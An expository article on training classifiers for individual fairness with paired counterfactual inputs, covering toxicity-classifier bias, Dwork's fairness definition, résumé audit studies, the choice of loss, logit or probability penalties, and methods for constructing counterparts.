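# Individual fairness through paired-input training

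## The idea and the background it needs

Paired-input training teaches a machine-learning model to give the same answer to two inputs that differ only in something irrelevant to the decision, such as the name on a job application or the group that a comment mentions. Unlike most other methods for making automated decisions fairer, it works on matched pairs of inputs rather than averages over groups of people.

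*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical failure that paired-input training is meant to repair. A toxicity classifier, which estimates how likely a comment is to be rude or abusive, gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Neither sentence is insulting, but words like "gay" appear unusually often in the training comments that human raters marked as toxic, and the classifier had learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

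To train on pairs, a developer copies each comment that mentions a group and changes only the group term in the copy, called the counterpart. The model processes both versions, and the training procedure adds a penalty that grows with the difference between the two results. Training on many such pairs reduces the term's effect on the model's results.

Newer models still have this problem. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) describes toxicity classifiers that flag neutral or anti-racist comments because of the groups they mention. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four large language models 421 sentence templates, each filled in turn with seven different groups. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 0.95 on the full test suite, but changing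 only the group term reversed the verdict on 0.9% to 10.5% of the hateful templates, depending on the model. The bias was mostly in the opposite direction from the 2018 example. Two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The excess flagging of harmless sentences largely disappeared when Wang and Song compared identical wordings. A developer therefore cannot assume whether a group term will raise or lower the score.

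### Scores, losses and the penalty

A classifier is a function with many adjustable parameters that turns an input into a score for each possible class. With two classes, one raw score is enough, called the logit, z. It can be any number, and the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 corresponds to 50%, and the 98% and 2% in the example correspond to logits of about +3.9 and −3.9.

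The loss measures how badly a prediction fits the correct label. A common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. The correct label for both sentences is "not toxic", so the loss is about 3.91 on the first and 0.02 on the second. The absolute difference between them, 3.89, is the loss gap. The output gap is the difference between the outputs themselves, 0.96 in probabilities or about 7.8 in logits.

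Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The procedure takes a batch of labelled examples, computes the average loss, and works out for each parameter how quickly the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient. The procedure then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and starts again with the next batch. Paired-input training changes only the quantity that the steps reduce:

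objective = loss + λ × gap

The second term is the pairing penalty, and the penalty weight λ sets how much it counts. When λ is zero, this is ordinary training.

In a toy classifier that adds up one weight per word, the logits of "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" differ by exactly the weight of "gay" minus the weight of "straight", because the other words cancel out. Ordinary training raises the weight of "gay" because the word often appears in abusive comments. The penalty pulls the two weights towards each other at every step and does not act on the others, so the model has to rely on the other words in the comment. In a neural network the words interact, so the penalty affects many parameters, and equal scores on the training pairs no longer guarantee equal scores when the same words are swapped in a new sentence.

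The penalty is no use by itself. Yurochkin and Sun (2020) point out in *SENSEI* that a model can satisfy a requirement of this kind perfectly and still perform poorly, for instance by returning the same output for every input. The ordinary loss is still needed to train the model to tell toxic comments from harmless ones.

### Individual fairness

The principle behind the penalty is older than the method. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that people who are similar for the task at hand should receive similar treatment, a requirement now known as individual fairness. In their formal version a classifier M assigns to each person x a set of probabilities over the possible outcomes, and for every two people x and y it must satisfy

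D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities and d the distance between the two people. Later authors usually write the right-hand side as L × d(x, y), with a constant L that says how fast outputs may change as inputs change; Dwork and colleagues fold the constant into d. Suppose two loan applicants are 0.05 apart and the first has a 60% chance of approval. The second must then have a chance between 55% and 65%.

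The inequality concerns probabilities because, when inputs vary continuously, a yes-or-no rule can satisfy it only by giving everyone the same answer, as Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) observe in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*

Individual fairness depends on d, the fair metric, which should be small for two people who deserve the same treatment even if they differ in other ways. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator might impose the metric or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it would stay open to public debate. They conceded that justifying the assumption that such a metric is available was among the most challenging parts of their framework.

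For years many researchers dismissed individual fairness as impractical because it needs a metric for how similar two people are. Nobody has an agreed figure, for example, for how far apart two job applicants are when one has the better degree and the other has more experience. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) still name the missing metric as the bottleneck to wide adoption. They propose to infer it from experts' answers to questions of the form "is person i more similar to j or to k?", which people find easier than putting a number on a distance. Their method tolerates mistaken answers, but its guarantees assume that the answers reflect one true metric of a particular mathematical form, and experts who disagree about what counts as similar may not share one.

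Even with a metric, nobody can check every pair. The dataset of 160,000 comments that Garg and colleagues used contains about 12.8 billion pairs, and the inequality also covers comments that no one has written yet. Yurochkin and Sun add that violations can occur in regions of the input space so thin that no sample will reveal them, and that a restriction on every pair is hard to enforce during training.

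Counterparts avoid much of this difficulty. A developer who swaps the name on a résumé only has to judge that the original and the altered copy are at distance zero, or close to it, and does not need to know the distance between any two applicants. The inequality then requires equal or nearly equal outputs, whatever the value of L. This constraint is narrower, though, because equal scores on such pairs do not show how the model treats two different people with comparable careers.

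### Where group fairness parts from it

Group fairness requires decision rates or error rates to be equal on average across groups. An advertising example from Dwork and colleagues shows that a system can satisfy individual fairness and still fall far short of group fairness. Scaled to a town of 1,000 people, their example has a minority of 100, of whom 10 have good credit scores, and a majority of 900, of whom 810 do. The other 90 people in each group have poor scores. A lender shows an attractive loan offer to everyone with a good score and a worse offer to everyone else. If the credit score is the right measure of similarity, individual fairness holds, because people with similar scores see the same offer. Group fairness fails badly, because 90% of the majority sees the attractive offer, against 10% of the minority.

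The lender could show the attractive offer to half of each group by choosing 450 majority members with good scores and 50 minority members with poor ones. The rates would be equal, but all ten minority members with good scores would see a worse offer than the 50 with poor scores. Dwork and colleagues warn that a firm could do this maliciously, selecting unqualified members of a group to justify discriminating against that group later.

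For text classifiers too, neither equal error rates across groups nor identical outputs on paired sentences guarantees the other. Garg and colleagues consider two group terms that never occur in the same kinds of sentence. A model can classify every sentence in the data correctly, and so have equal error rates for both terms, yet fail whenever someone puts one term into the other's usual context. Another model can give identical outputs on every pair and still be wrong about most sentences in which one of the terms normally appears.

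Ben-David and colleagues distinguish individual fairness from other notions by the evidence that proves a violation. Their example is a rejected university applicant who later graduates with distinction from a similar institution. That outcome suggests that the first university made a mistake, but proving unfairness requires a comparison with someone else, such as a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades. They call a notion of fairness individual when a small, bounded set of people and decisions is enough to prove any violation, regardless of the rest of the data. Two people are enough to prove a violation of Dwork's inequality. Equal acceptance rates do not meet this definition, because adding or removing one person can change the verdict.

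A model's scores on an example and its counterpart form such a two-member proof, though the counterpart is usually a hypothetical person. Ben-David and colleagues caution that counting hypothetical people may make a measure of unfairness too strict.

They also want a fairness notion to identify who is being mistreated, which neither Dwork's inequality nor an absolute gap does. In another of their examples, a rule accepts one person and rejects many others who are just like them. With either measure, the easiest way to remove the unfairness is to reject that one person too, which leaves somebody worse off and nobody better off. A pairing penalty can shrink a gap in the same way, by worsening the better result. In the toxicity case the labels prevent this, because "not toxic" is correct for both sentences and the ordinary loss pulls both scores down. That protection weakens if the labels themselves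 are biased.

### The résumé experiment

Economists were comparing matched applications well before anyone trained a model on pairs. In a correspondence study, investigators send employers fictitious applications and vary a single trait. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé an African-American-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and surveyed people on the street in Chicago to check that they associated the names with the intended race.

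Half of the 4,870 résumés had White-sounding names and half had African-American-sounding names. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with African-American-sounding names. This difference of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the effect of eight additional years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for applicants with White-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for the others, a statistically insignificant increase.

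Because the names were assigned at random, the gap in callbacks must come from the names. Bertrand and Mullainathan caution that a callback is not a job offer, that some employers may not have noticed the name or may not have read it as a sign of race, and that people with distinctive names may not represent everyone in their group. The caution about names also applies to model training, where a swapped name is only a stand-in for the trait that matters.

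Paired training can compare how a model treats the same résumé under two different names. "Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" could not test individual employers this way, because sending one employer two copies of a résumé under different names might well have revealed the experiment. Each employer received different résumés instead, and the study compares averages over thousands of applications. It therefore cannot show that a particular employer would have called Greg but not Jamal on the same record. A model that scores each application separately keeps no memory of the last one, so an auditor can submit both copies and compare the scores.

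Yurochkin and Sun write the study in this paired form, as the probability that a decision changes when the name does: P{h(X) ≠ h(T(X))}, where h is the decision rule, X a résumé and T the operation that swaps the name. This formula counts every reversal, whereas Bertrand and Mullainathan measured a difference between averages, in which reversals in opposite directions cancel out. Their 3.2-point gap is therefore best read as an estimate of the minimum share of decisions that the name could have changed. In *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019) model their audit of a classifier on the correspondence study and train the classifier to pass it.

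### From altered images to altered names

The penalty came from computer vision. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, wanted image models to give steady answers when compression, resizing or cropping changed a picture in ways that people can hardly see. They made a noisy copy of each training image and penalised the distance between the model's outputs on the two versions. They computed the ordinary loss on the clean image only, because training for the task on noisy copies as well had made the model fit worse. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, used a similar penalty to defend against images that an attacker has deliberately altered to cause a mistake. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) broke this defence four months later in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial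 Logit Pairing*. Garg and colleagues kept the penalty but replaced the attacker's noise with a swapped identity term, and named the result counterfactual logit pairing. Two further methods, SenSR from Yurochkin and colleagues and SenSeI from Yurochkin and Sun, search during training, as an attacker would, for the permitted alteration that does the most damage. Since then, according to the survey in *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026), researchers have revisited how to measure individual fairness and have developed training methods that come with a formal proof that the finished model satisfies it.

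## Choosing what to equalise: losses, logits or predictions

Anyone who trains on pairs has to decide which difference between an example and its counterpart to penalise. All the options fit the earlier objective, averaged over the training examples, with any pairing penalty in place of the gap:

objective = ordinary loss + λ × pairing penalty

Most methods use such a penalty because strict constraints on every similar pair are generally intractable, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that objectives of this kind also let a developer explore the whole range of compromises between accuracy and fairness, here by gradually raising λ.

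The penalty can compare the two losses, the two logits or the two sets of probabilities. The choice determines which models count as fair and the value of λ at which training starts to reward worse answers.

### The main forms

The clean loss ℓ is the loss on the original example, and ℓ′ is the loss on its counterpart, both computed with the original's label. The loss gap is |ℓ − ℓ′|. Yurochkin and colleagues use a related quantity in their theory, where a model counts as individually fair if an auditor cannot raise its average loss much by moving examples to comparable ones.

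The logit gap measures how far apart the model's raw scores are for the two inputs. Garg and colleagues penalise the absolute difference |z − z′|, while Kannan and colleagues use a squared distance and mention the absolute difference as an alternative. With K classes there are K logits, and Yurochkin and Sun average the squared differences over them. Squaring makes large gaps count for much more relative to small ones. Logits do not depend on the label, so a developer can also apply this penalty to unlabelled text.

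Other penalties compare probabilities. Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022) use the absolute difference |p − p′| in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* averages the absolute difference in output over pairs of people within a set distance of each other, so the formula does not require artificial counterparts. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) tests the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which sums p × ln(p/p′) over all classes. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and its value depends on which set comes first.

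The symbols in these papers can mislead. Yurochkin and Sun write ρ for the penalty weight and use λ for something else. Benussi and colleagues do write λ, but theirs runs the other way:

λ × loss + (1 − λ) × |p − p′|

With λ = 1 this is ordinary training, and with λ = 0 the labels are not used. Dividing the objective by λ gives the usual form with a penalty weight of (1 − λ)/λ, so the paper's λ values of 0.5 and 0.2 correspond to weights of 1 and 4.

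An example often has more than one counterpart. A sentence with 25 possible group terms has 25 versions and 300 pairs. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, deal with all the versions at once by penalising the variance within the set. They developed the method for images, where a set contains pictures of the same object with the same label, such as several photographs of one person wearing glasses. They define two penalties, one on the variance of the model's prediction within each set and the other on the variance of the loss. For neural network classifiers, they apply the prediction penalty to the logits. Either penalty can use the standard deviation instead of the variance.

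For a group of two, these penalties reduce to familiar ones, since the standard deviation of the loss is half the absolute loss gap and the variance of the logit is a quarter of the squared logit gap. An example without counterparts forms a group of one with zero variance, so it contributes only its ordinary loss. Because members of a group must share a label, the penalty excludes asymmetric pairs, provided both versions have correct labels.

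The variance penalty can work with a few groups. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen give a two-dimensional example with 20,000 training points, of which 500 are grouped. The test data shift along a direction that should not affect the classification. Ordinary training misclassified about 51% of the test points, while training with the penalty at λ = 1 misclassified almost none.

Training can also equalise something inside the model, such as its attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly each feature influences the others. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) describes a method by Dong and Quan for tabular data such as insurance records. The method penalises differences in attention weights between the original record and copies with a changed sensitive feature. Equal attention weights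 alone do not ensure equal outputs, because the changed feature is still part of the input. Anderson and colleagues add that the method has no formal causal guarantee about how the sensitive feature affects the prediction.

### One pair under each penalty

A classifier with ordinary training scored the two harmless sentences about gay and straight people 0.98 and 0.02 toxic, giving losses of 3.91 and 0.02. After Garg and colleagues trained a model with the absolute logit gap as the penalty and λ = 5, both sentences scored 0.14. The loss on each is then −ln 0.86, or 0.15, and every penalty in the table below falls to zero. The average loss on the pair drops from 1.97 to 0.15, although the loss on the "straight" sentence rises from 0.02.

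The table compares this pair's scores after ordinary training with those of two invented pairs. In the second column, the model is confidently right on both versions, giving the correct label probabilities of 98% and 99.9%. In the last column, it is confidently wrong on both, giving the correct label only 2% and 0.1%.

| Penalty | Toxicity scores of 0.98 and 0.02 | Both right (0.98 and 0.999) | Both wrong (0.02 and 0.001) |
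|---|---|---|---|
| Loss gap | 3.89 | 0.019 | 3.00 |
| Absolute logit gap | 7.78 | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| Squared logit gap | 60.6 | 9.09 | 9.09 |
| Absolute probability gap | 0.96 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| KL divergence, depending on order | 3.74 | 0.016 or 0.041 | 0.016 or 0.041 |

When both predictions are confidently right, as with 0.98 and 0.999, the loss gap is almost nothing but the logit gap is 3.01. Near the middle of the scale, the same logit gap would separate probabilities of 0.18 and 0.82, which fall on opposite sides of a 50% threshold. A logit penalty therefore reduces differences that change no decision, while a loss penalty has little effect on them. If a moderation team only removes comments above a threshold, the difference between 0.98 and 0.999 hardly matters. It may matter if the team ranks comments by score and reads from the top.

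The loss gap is also the only penalty in the table that differs between the last two columns. It is large when a mistake gets worse and small when a correct answer becomes more certain.

The effect of a given λ also depends on the formula it multiplies. On the first pair, the squared logit gap is about eight times the absolute gap, but for two logits 0.1 apart, the squared gap is only a tenth of the absolute one. Yurochkin and Sun set the weight to 5, as in the example above, when they reran Garg and colleagues' method on comments, but they used the mean squared logit difference, so the two settings are not equally strict.

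### What equal losses guarantee

With two classes and a shared label, equal cross-entropy losses mean equal predictions. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct label and always falls as that probability rises, so equal losses require equal probabilities for that label. The probabilities sum to one, so those for the other class are equal too.

With three classes this no longer holds. Suppose class 1 is correct, and the model gives the three classes probabilities of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) on the original and (0.4, 0.6, 0) on the counterpart. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, so both losses are −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, and the loss gap is zero. Yet the model predicts class 1 for the original and class 2 for the counterpart.

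A classifier that predicts occupations from biographies could fail in this way. It might give a surgeon described as "he" 40% for surgeon, 30% for physician and 30% for dentist, and the same surgeon described as "she" 40% for surgeon and 60% for nurse. Yurochkin and Sun tested their method on a dataset of biographies with 28 occupations, so probability could shift among 27 incorrect ones.

Penalties on outputs avoid this. Yang and colleagues note that if either the squared logit distance or the KL divergence is zero on every example and all its permitted alterations, the model must treat the versions identically. With several classes, a zero logit distance requires more than identical predictions. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of (2, 1, 0) and (5, 4, 3) give the same prediction, but their squared distance is 27.

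### Similar outputs or similar losses

Yurochkin and Sun prefer to compare outputs rather than losses, because requiring similar outputs is stricter and implies similar losses. They add that comparing outputs is much closer to the original definition of individual fairness, which does not mention labels.

How well the implication holds depends on whether the output is a logit or a probability. With two classes, a short calculation (not from their paper) shows that the loss changes by at most one unit for each unit of change in the logit, so the loss gap can never exceed the logit gap. No such bound holds for probabilities. In the last column of the table, they differ by only 0.019, while the losses differ by 3.

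They also argue, on practical grounds, that a requirement on losses ties accuracy to fairness, and that these two goals usually conflict. Keeping the goals in separate terms lets a developer adjust the balance between them.

The earlier SenSR paper by Yurochkin and colleagues described the same tie without treating it as a drawback. Its requirement caps the loss on the worst comparable inputs, so the model has to be accurate, with outputs close to the training label, as well as stable. This rules out a model that gives everyone the same output, even though such a model passes any comparison of outputs.

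A low enough cap on the loss rules out a model that gives every comment a 50% chance of being toxic, but a penalty on the loss gap does not. The model's loss is 0.69 on every example and every counterpart, so its loss gap is always zero. The SenSR paper uses both standards. Its formal definition caps the worst-case loss, which excludes this model if the cap is below 0.69, but its later theorem on training measures fairness by a gap, so the model counts as perfectly fair. A developer who penalises the loss gap therefore needs the ordinary loss just as much as one who penalises logits.

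### How the loss gap relates to augmentation and worst-case training

The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. Applied to the two losses, this gives

max(ℓ, ℓ′) = (ℓ + ℓ′)/2 + |ℓ − ℓ′|/2

For the two sentences in the example, the average is 1.97 and half the gap is 1.95, which add up to the larger loss of 3.91, apart from rounding. The identity connects three ways of training. Minimising the average alone is data augmentation, where a developer adds the counterparts to the training set with the original labels and trains as usual. Minimising the left-hand side is worst-case training over the two versions, and the difference between these two objectives is the gap penalty.

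If the ordinary loss is the average over both versions, adding λ times the gap gives

(½ + λ) × higher loss + (½ − λ) × lower loss

At λ = 0 both versions count equally, as in augmentation. At λ = 0.25 the version with the higher loss has three times the weight of the other. At λ = 0.5 only the higher loss counts, so the objective is exactly worst-case training over the pair. Beyond 0.5 the lower loss has a negative weight.

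*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes the same kind of weighting for whole datasets, such as images from different sources. It minimises the worst weighted combination of the datasets' average losses, where the weights can be negative. With two datasets, this corresponds to penalising the absolute difference between their average losses. For instance, weighting the higher loss by 2 and the lower by −1 gives the mean of the two losses plus 1.5 times the gap between them.

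Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen extend the connection to a continuous range of alterations. In a pair, half the gap is the standard deviation, so the identity says that the worst loss is the mean plus one standard deviation. They prove an approximate counterpart for alterations up to a strength ξ, which they measure against the variation already present in the training data:

worst average loss ≈ ordinary loss + √ξ × average standard deviation of the loss within groups

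A developer who expects alterations up to strength ξ should therefore set λ to √ξ. The approximation is good only when both the expected alterations and the variation in the training data are small. It also concerns the loss-based penalty, whereas Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen penalise the variance of the logits when they train neural network classifiers. When the strength of future alterations is unknown, they suggest the largest λ that does not considerably raise the loss on held-out data.

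### When the penalty rewards a worse answer

Many methods compute the ordinary loss on the original only. Combining that with the loss gap changes the weights. When the counterpart has the higher loss,

ℓ + λ(ℓ′ − ℓ) = λℓ′ − (λ − 1)ℓ

This rearrangement and the resulting limits on λ are direct calculations, not published findings. When λ is below 1, both losses have positive weights. When λ is 1, the clean loss cancels and the model trains on the counterpart alone. Yang and colleagues note the same cancellation when the counterpart is the most damaging alteration of each image, so that adding the loss difference to the clean loss gives adversarial training. When λ is above 1, the clean loss has a negative weight, so the objective improves if the model does worse on the original.

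Suppose λ is 5, the clean loss is 0.1 and the counterpart's loss is 0.5. The objective is 0.1 + 5 × 0.4 = 2.1. Lowering the counterpart's loss by 0.1 would reduce the objective by 0.5, and raising the clean loss by 0.1 would reduce it by 0.4. A model with a loss of 0.5 on both versions would bring the objective down from 2.1 to 0.5 without doing better on either.

When the original has the higher loss, the objective is (1 + λ)ℓ − λℓ′. Any positive λ then means that a worse prediction on the counterpart lowers the objective, because there is no ordinary loss on the counterpart to offset the penalty. In general, λ should not exceed the weight that the ordinary loss gives to the better-predicted version. The limit is 0.5 if the ordinary loss averages the two versions and 1 if it adds them. If it covers only the original, the limit is 1 when the original is better predicted and 0 when the counterpart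 is. Above the limit, the model can lower the objective by levelling down, which means worsening the better prediction, for as long as a gap remains.

A λ above the limit does not always do harm. The objective cannot fall below zero and reaches zero only when both losses do, so if the model is flexible enough to predict both versions well, the best solution is still to get both right. A λ this large can do harm when the model cannot predict both well, for example because it is too simple or because the pair is asymmetric and the original's label is wrong for the counterpart.

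Sometimes it is right to raise a low training loss. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* gives an example using images of handwritten digits. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training data, but the relation between colour and label is reversed in the test data. Forcing equal losses across the training sets raised the training loss but made the model rely on shape, and it did better on the test data. The same paper warns that its method cannot distinguish a dataset that the model has fitted badly from one that is inherently noisy, so it can make predictions equally bad on every dataset.

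Logit penalties can also pull down a correct prediction, and at much smaller values of λ. If the model gives the correct label probability p, the ordinary loss pushes its logit up with strength 1 − p, while a penalty on the absolute logit gap pulls it towards the counterpart's logit with constant strength λ. For an original that the model gets right with 98% probability, the upward push is only 0.02. Any larger λ pulls the prediction towards a weaker counterpart until the gap closes or p falls to 1 − λ. The loss rises slowly at first, by only 0.019 as p falls from 0.999 to 0.98. If λ is 1 or more, the penalty keeps pulling the original down until the gap closes.

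### Blocking the gradient

A developer who penalises the loss gap can keep λ below the limit and accept that some of the gap may remain. Another option is to block the gradient through the clean loss, so that ℓ counts as a constant inside the penalty (PyTorch calls this "detach"). When the counterpart has the higher loss, each training step then reduces ℓ + λℓ′, where both weights are positive however large λ is.

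This remedy fails when the original has the higher loss, because the step then follows the gradient of ℓ − λℓ′ and pushes the counterpart's loss up. It is safer to block the gradient through the lower of the two losses. Each step then reduces the clean loss plus λ times the higher loss, and the penalty no longer directly rewards a worse prediction. A step that improves one prediction may still worsen the other, because both depend on the same parameters.

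Blocking the gradient through the lower loss also removes a useful correction. "Some people are straight" received a very low toxicity score partly because of the word "straight", and equal treatment required that score to rise slightly. With blocking, the penalty no longer pushes the score up, and the gap can close only as the loss on the other sentence falls. The developer also has to track the gap separately, because the training steps no longer follow the full gradient of the objective that the software reports.

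### Which penalty works best in practice

The direct comparisons come from image recognition. Yang and colleagues trained models to recognise small pictures of objects and animals, then rotated each test picture by up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to three pixels. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right for all 775 such alterations of the picture. Training on the loss of the worst of ten random alterations, which is the loss-difference penalty at λ = 1, reached 71.2%. Training on the ordinary loss on the original plus a squared logit distance reached 75.6%, and replacing that distance with the KL divergence raised accuracy to 77.3%. On photographs of house numbers, the three methods reached 90.4%, 92.2% and 92.3%. Yang and colleagues chose λ for the output penalties by this same test accuracy, which favours those penalties somewhat but probably doesn't fully explain their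 lead of four to six points on the first dataset.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) compared six measures on two image datasets in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, and preferred the squared logit distance. When they changed the contrast of the object pictures, worst-case accuracy was nearly the same with the squared distance (83.4%) and the absolute distance (83.1%), but lower with the KL divergence (79.5%) and with augmentation alone (77.7%). The KL penalty was also sometimes unstable. In one experiment on handwritten digits, its accuracy averaged 68.7% with a standard deviation of 41 points, against about 99% for both logit distances.

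Wang and colleagues also report that penalising the final probabilities worked substantially worse than penalising logits, whereas Yang and colleagues had their best results with a divergence between probabilities. The size of the gradients may explain this. At a probability of 0.98 or 0.02, a small change in the logit moves the probability by only about 2% of that change. The absolute probability gap therefore has a small gradient for a pair of sentences scored 0.98 and 0.02, although that pair needs the most correction. The KL divergence has a much larger gradient for the same pair, because its gradient with respect to the second logit equals the difference between the probabilities, which is 0.96. A developer who wants to equalise probabilities is probably better off with the KL divergence than with a plain difference.

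Neither study involved names, pronouns or group terms. Yurochkin and Sun cite Yang and colleagues' comparison to support their choice of the mean squared logit difference, and leave other distances to future work.

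## Making the counterparts, and deciding which pairs should be equal

A pairing penalty pulls the outputs for two paired inputs together, whether or not those inputs should be treated equally. Whoever makes the pairs therefore decides which differences the model is trained to ignore, and a badly made counterpart trains it towards a mistake.

### Swapping words

For text, the simplest method uses a list of group terms. Garg and colleagues used 50 terms, training on 35 and keeping 12 single words and 3 two-word phrases for testing. During training, their program replaces every listed term in a comment with another chosen at random, making only one counterpart per comment to save computation.

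Word swaps typically go wrong because they leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. Swapping one word in "Christians go to church" gives "Jews go to church", but the natural counterpart is "Jews go to temple", which takes two changes. Swapping pronouns can also make a sentence ungrammatical. "Her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", so a list that always replaces it with "him" turns "her patients" into "him patients".

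In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) measured how often such methods fail. They tried four ways of removing the reference to Islam from 200 harmless comments. Three of the researchers then rated the results without knowing which method had produced each one. A good counterpart had to read fluently, no longer refer to Islam, keep the original's label and stay close to its meaning.

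| Method | Rated good | Common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the listed words | 33.0% | Broken sentences (only 46.6% were fluent) |
| Replacing them with Christian equivalents | 84.5% | Some references to Islam remain |
| Polyjuice, a general-purpose rewriting model | 10.5% | Most references to Islam remain |
| Rewriting by a large language model | 62.3% | Some references to Islam remain |

Word replacement did less well on other topics. Only 50% of the counterparts were good for comments about Judaism or sexual orientation, and 35% for comments about transgender people, though these figures come from 20 comments each. Fryer and colleagues suggest this is partly because people rarely name the majority. They usually write "athletes", so a comment about "cisgender athletes" still hints at transgender athletes. The raters were all white citizens of Western countries, and Fryer and colleagues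 acknowledge that this may have influenced what they considered a neutral replacement.

### Flipping a column

In a table of people, a developer can copy a row and change one entry. Yurochkin and colleagues did this with census records of about 45,000 people, used to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. They made one copy of each person as a husband and one as a wife. Separately, they made four copies of each person, one for each combination of two genders and two racial categories.

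A flip is easy to compute and exact, but every other column keeps its old value, so the copy can describe an unlikely person, such as a wife whose gender column says "male". A model can also pass the test by not using the flipped column. Yurochkin and colleagues trained a comparison model without access to gender, race, or the combination of other features that best predicted gender. It necessarily gave all four copies the same prediction, but changing "husband" to "wife" still reversed its prediction for 13.2% of people.

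### Changing an attribute together with its effects

A more ambitious approach is to describe the same person as they would have been if they had belonged to another group. Counterfactual fairness requires the prediction to be the same for the person and this counterpart. To construct the counterpart, a developer needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others.

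Suppose, in an invented example, that a defendant's number of prior arrests follows

arrests = 1 + 2g + u

where g is 1 for members of a heavily policed group and 0 for everyone else, and u stands for everything else about the person. A defendant with g = 1 and five arrests must have u = 2. Setting g to 0 and keeping u gives a counterpart with three arrests, whereas a column flip would leave all five in place.

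The counterpart's accuracy depends on the equation. If the true effect of group membership were 1 rather than 2, the counterpart should have four arrests. Anderson and colleagues note that data often cannot determine such numbers, because unmeasured factors may affect several features at once. Since developers usually cannot confirm which causal model is true, some researchers have argued for requiring approximate fairness under several plausible models. The developer also has to decide which effects of group membership to undo. A lender might consider income a legitimate reason for a decision even if group membership affects income. Garg and colleagues mention path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness, which let the developer specify which causal paths are acceptable.

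Some scholars object that race cannot be changed in this way. Garg and colleagues summarise Issa Kohler-Hausmann's argument that, because most social scientists regard race as socially constructed, it may make little sense to alter a person's race and everything associated with it. In terms of the equation, the objection is that no u exists that would be the same person without the effects of race. Epidemiologists have had a similar dispute over causal claims about race.

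Garg and colleagues reply that they change words in a text, not anyone's identity. That is a good answer for comments that mention a group, but a weaker one for a court record or a loan application, where the entry in the race column stands for a person's whole history. Changing that entry can still show whether a model uses it, but not how the same person would have fared as a member of another race.

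### Rewriting by a language model

Anderson and colleagues ask a language model which other features should change when race does, instead of writing causal equations. They use the pairs for activation steering, which shifts a trained model's internal activations to weaken the influence of race without retraining. Their data cover urinary tract infections in children under two and reoffending among defendants in Broward County, Florida (the COMPAS dataset).

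Anderson and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model each record and the permitted values for every column, and asked what the record would look like if the person's race were different. They instructed it to change only features that race could plausibly affect and to avoid stereotypes, and gave it no causal rules. A program checked whether each answer had the right format and permitted values, and the model had up to five rounds to refine it. Records that still had no valid counterpart were counted as failures and left out.

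They then checked the valid counterparts against a causal graph that the LiNGAM algorithm had estimated from the data. In the infection data, 127 of 398 counterparts (32%) violated at least one estimated dependency between features, as did 843 of 3,696 (23%) in COMPAS. Discarding these left 271 pairs in the infection data and 2,853 in COMPAS.

This check is uncertain too. LiNGAM assumes linear relationships, non-Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes, but all seven features in the infection data are binary, and a linear model describes binary features poorly. Removing the failures may also skew the sample towards people whose records are easy to rewrite.

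Anderson and colleagues derived one steering direction from each dataset with each kind of pair, and tested all four on both datasets. Directions from column flips reduced the average effect of race on the predicted probability by 0.089 to 0.154 in three tests, but increased it by 0.165 in the fourth. Directions from rewritten records reduced it in all four tests, by 0.018 to 0.088. Accuracy fell by up to 5.5 percentage points with flips and up to 2 points with rewrites. Anderson and colleagues suggest that flips produce unrealistic records, so the direction learned from them reflects more than race. But the two kinds of pair also differed in number and filtering, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of realism.

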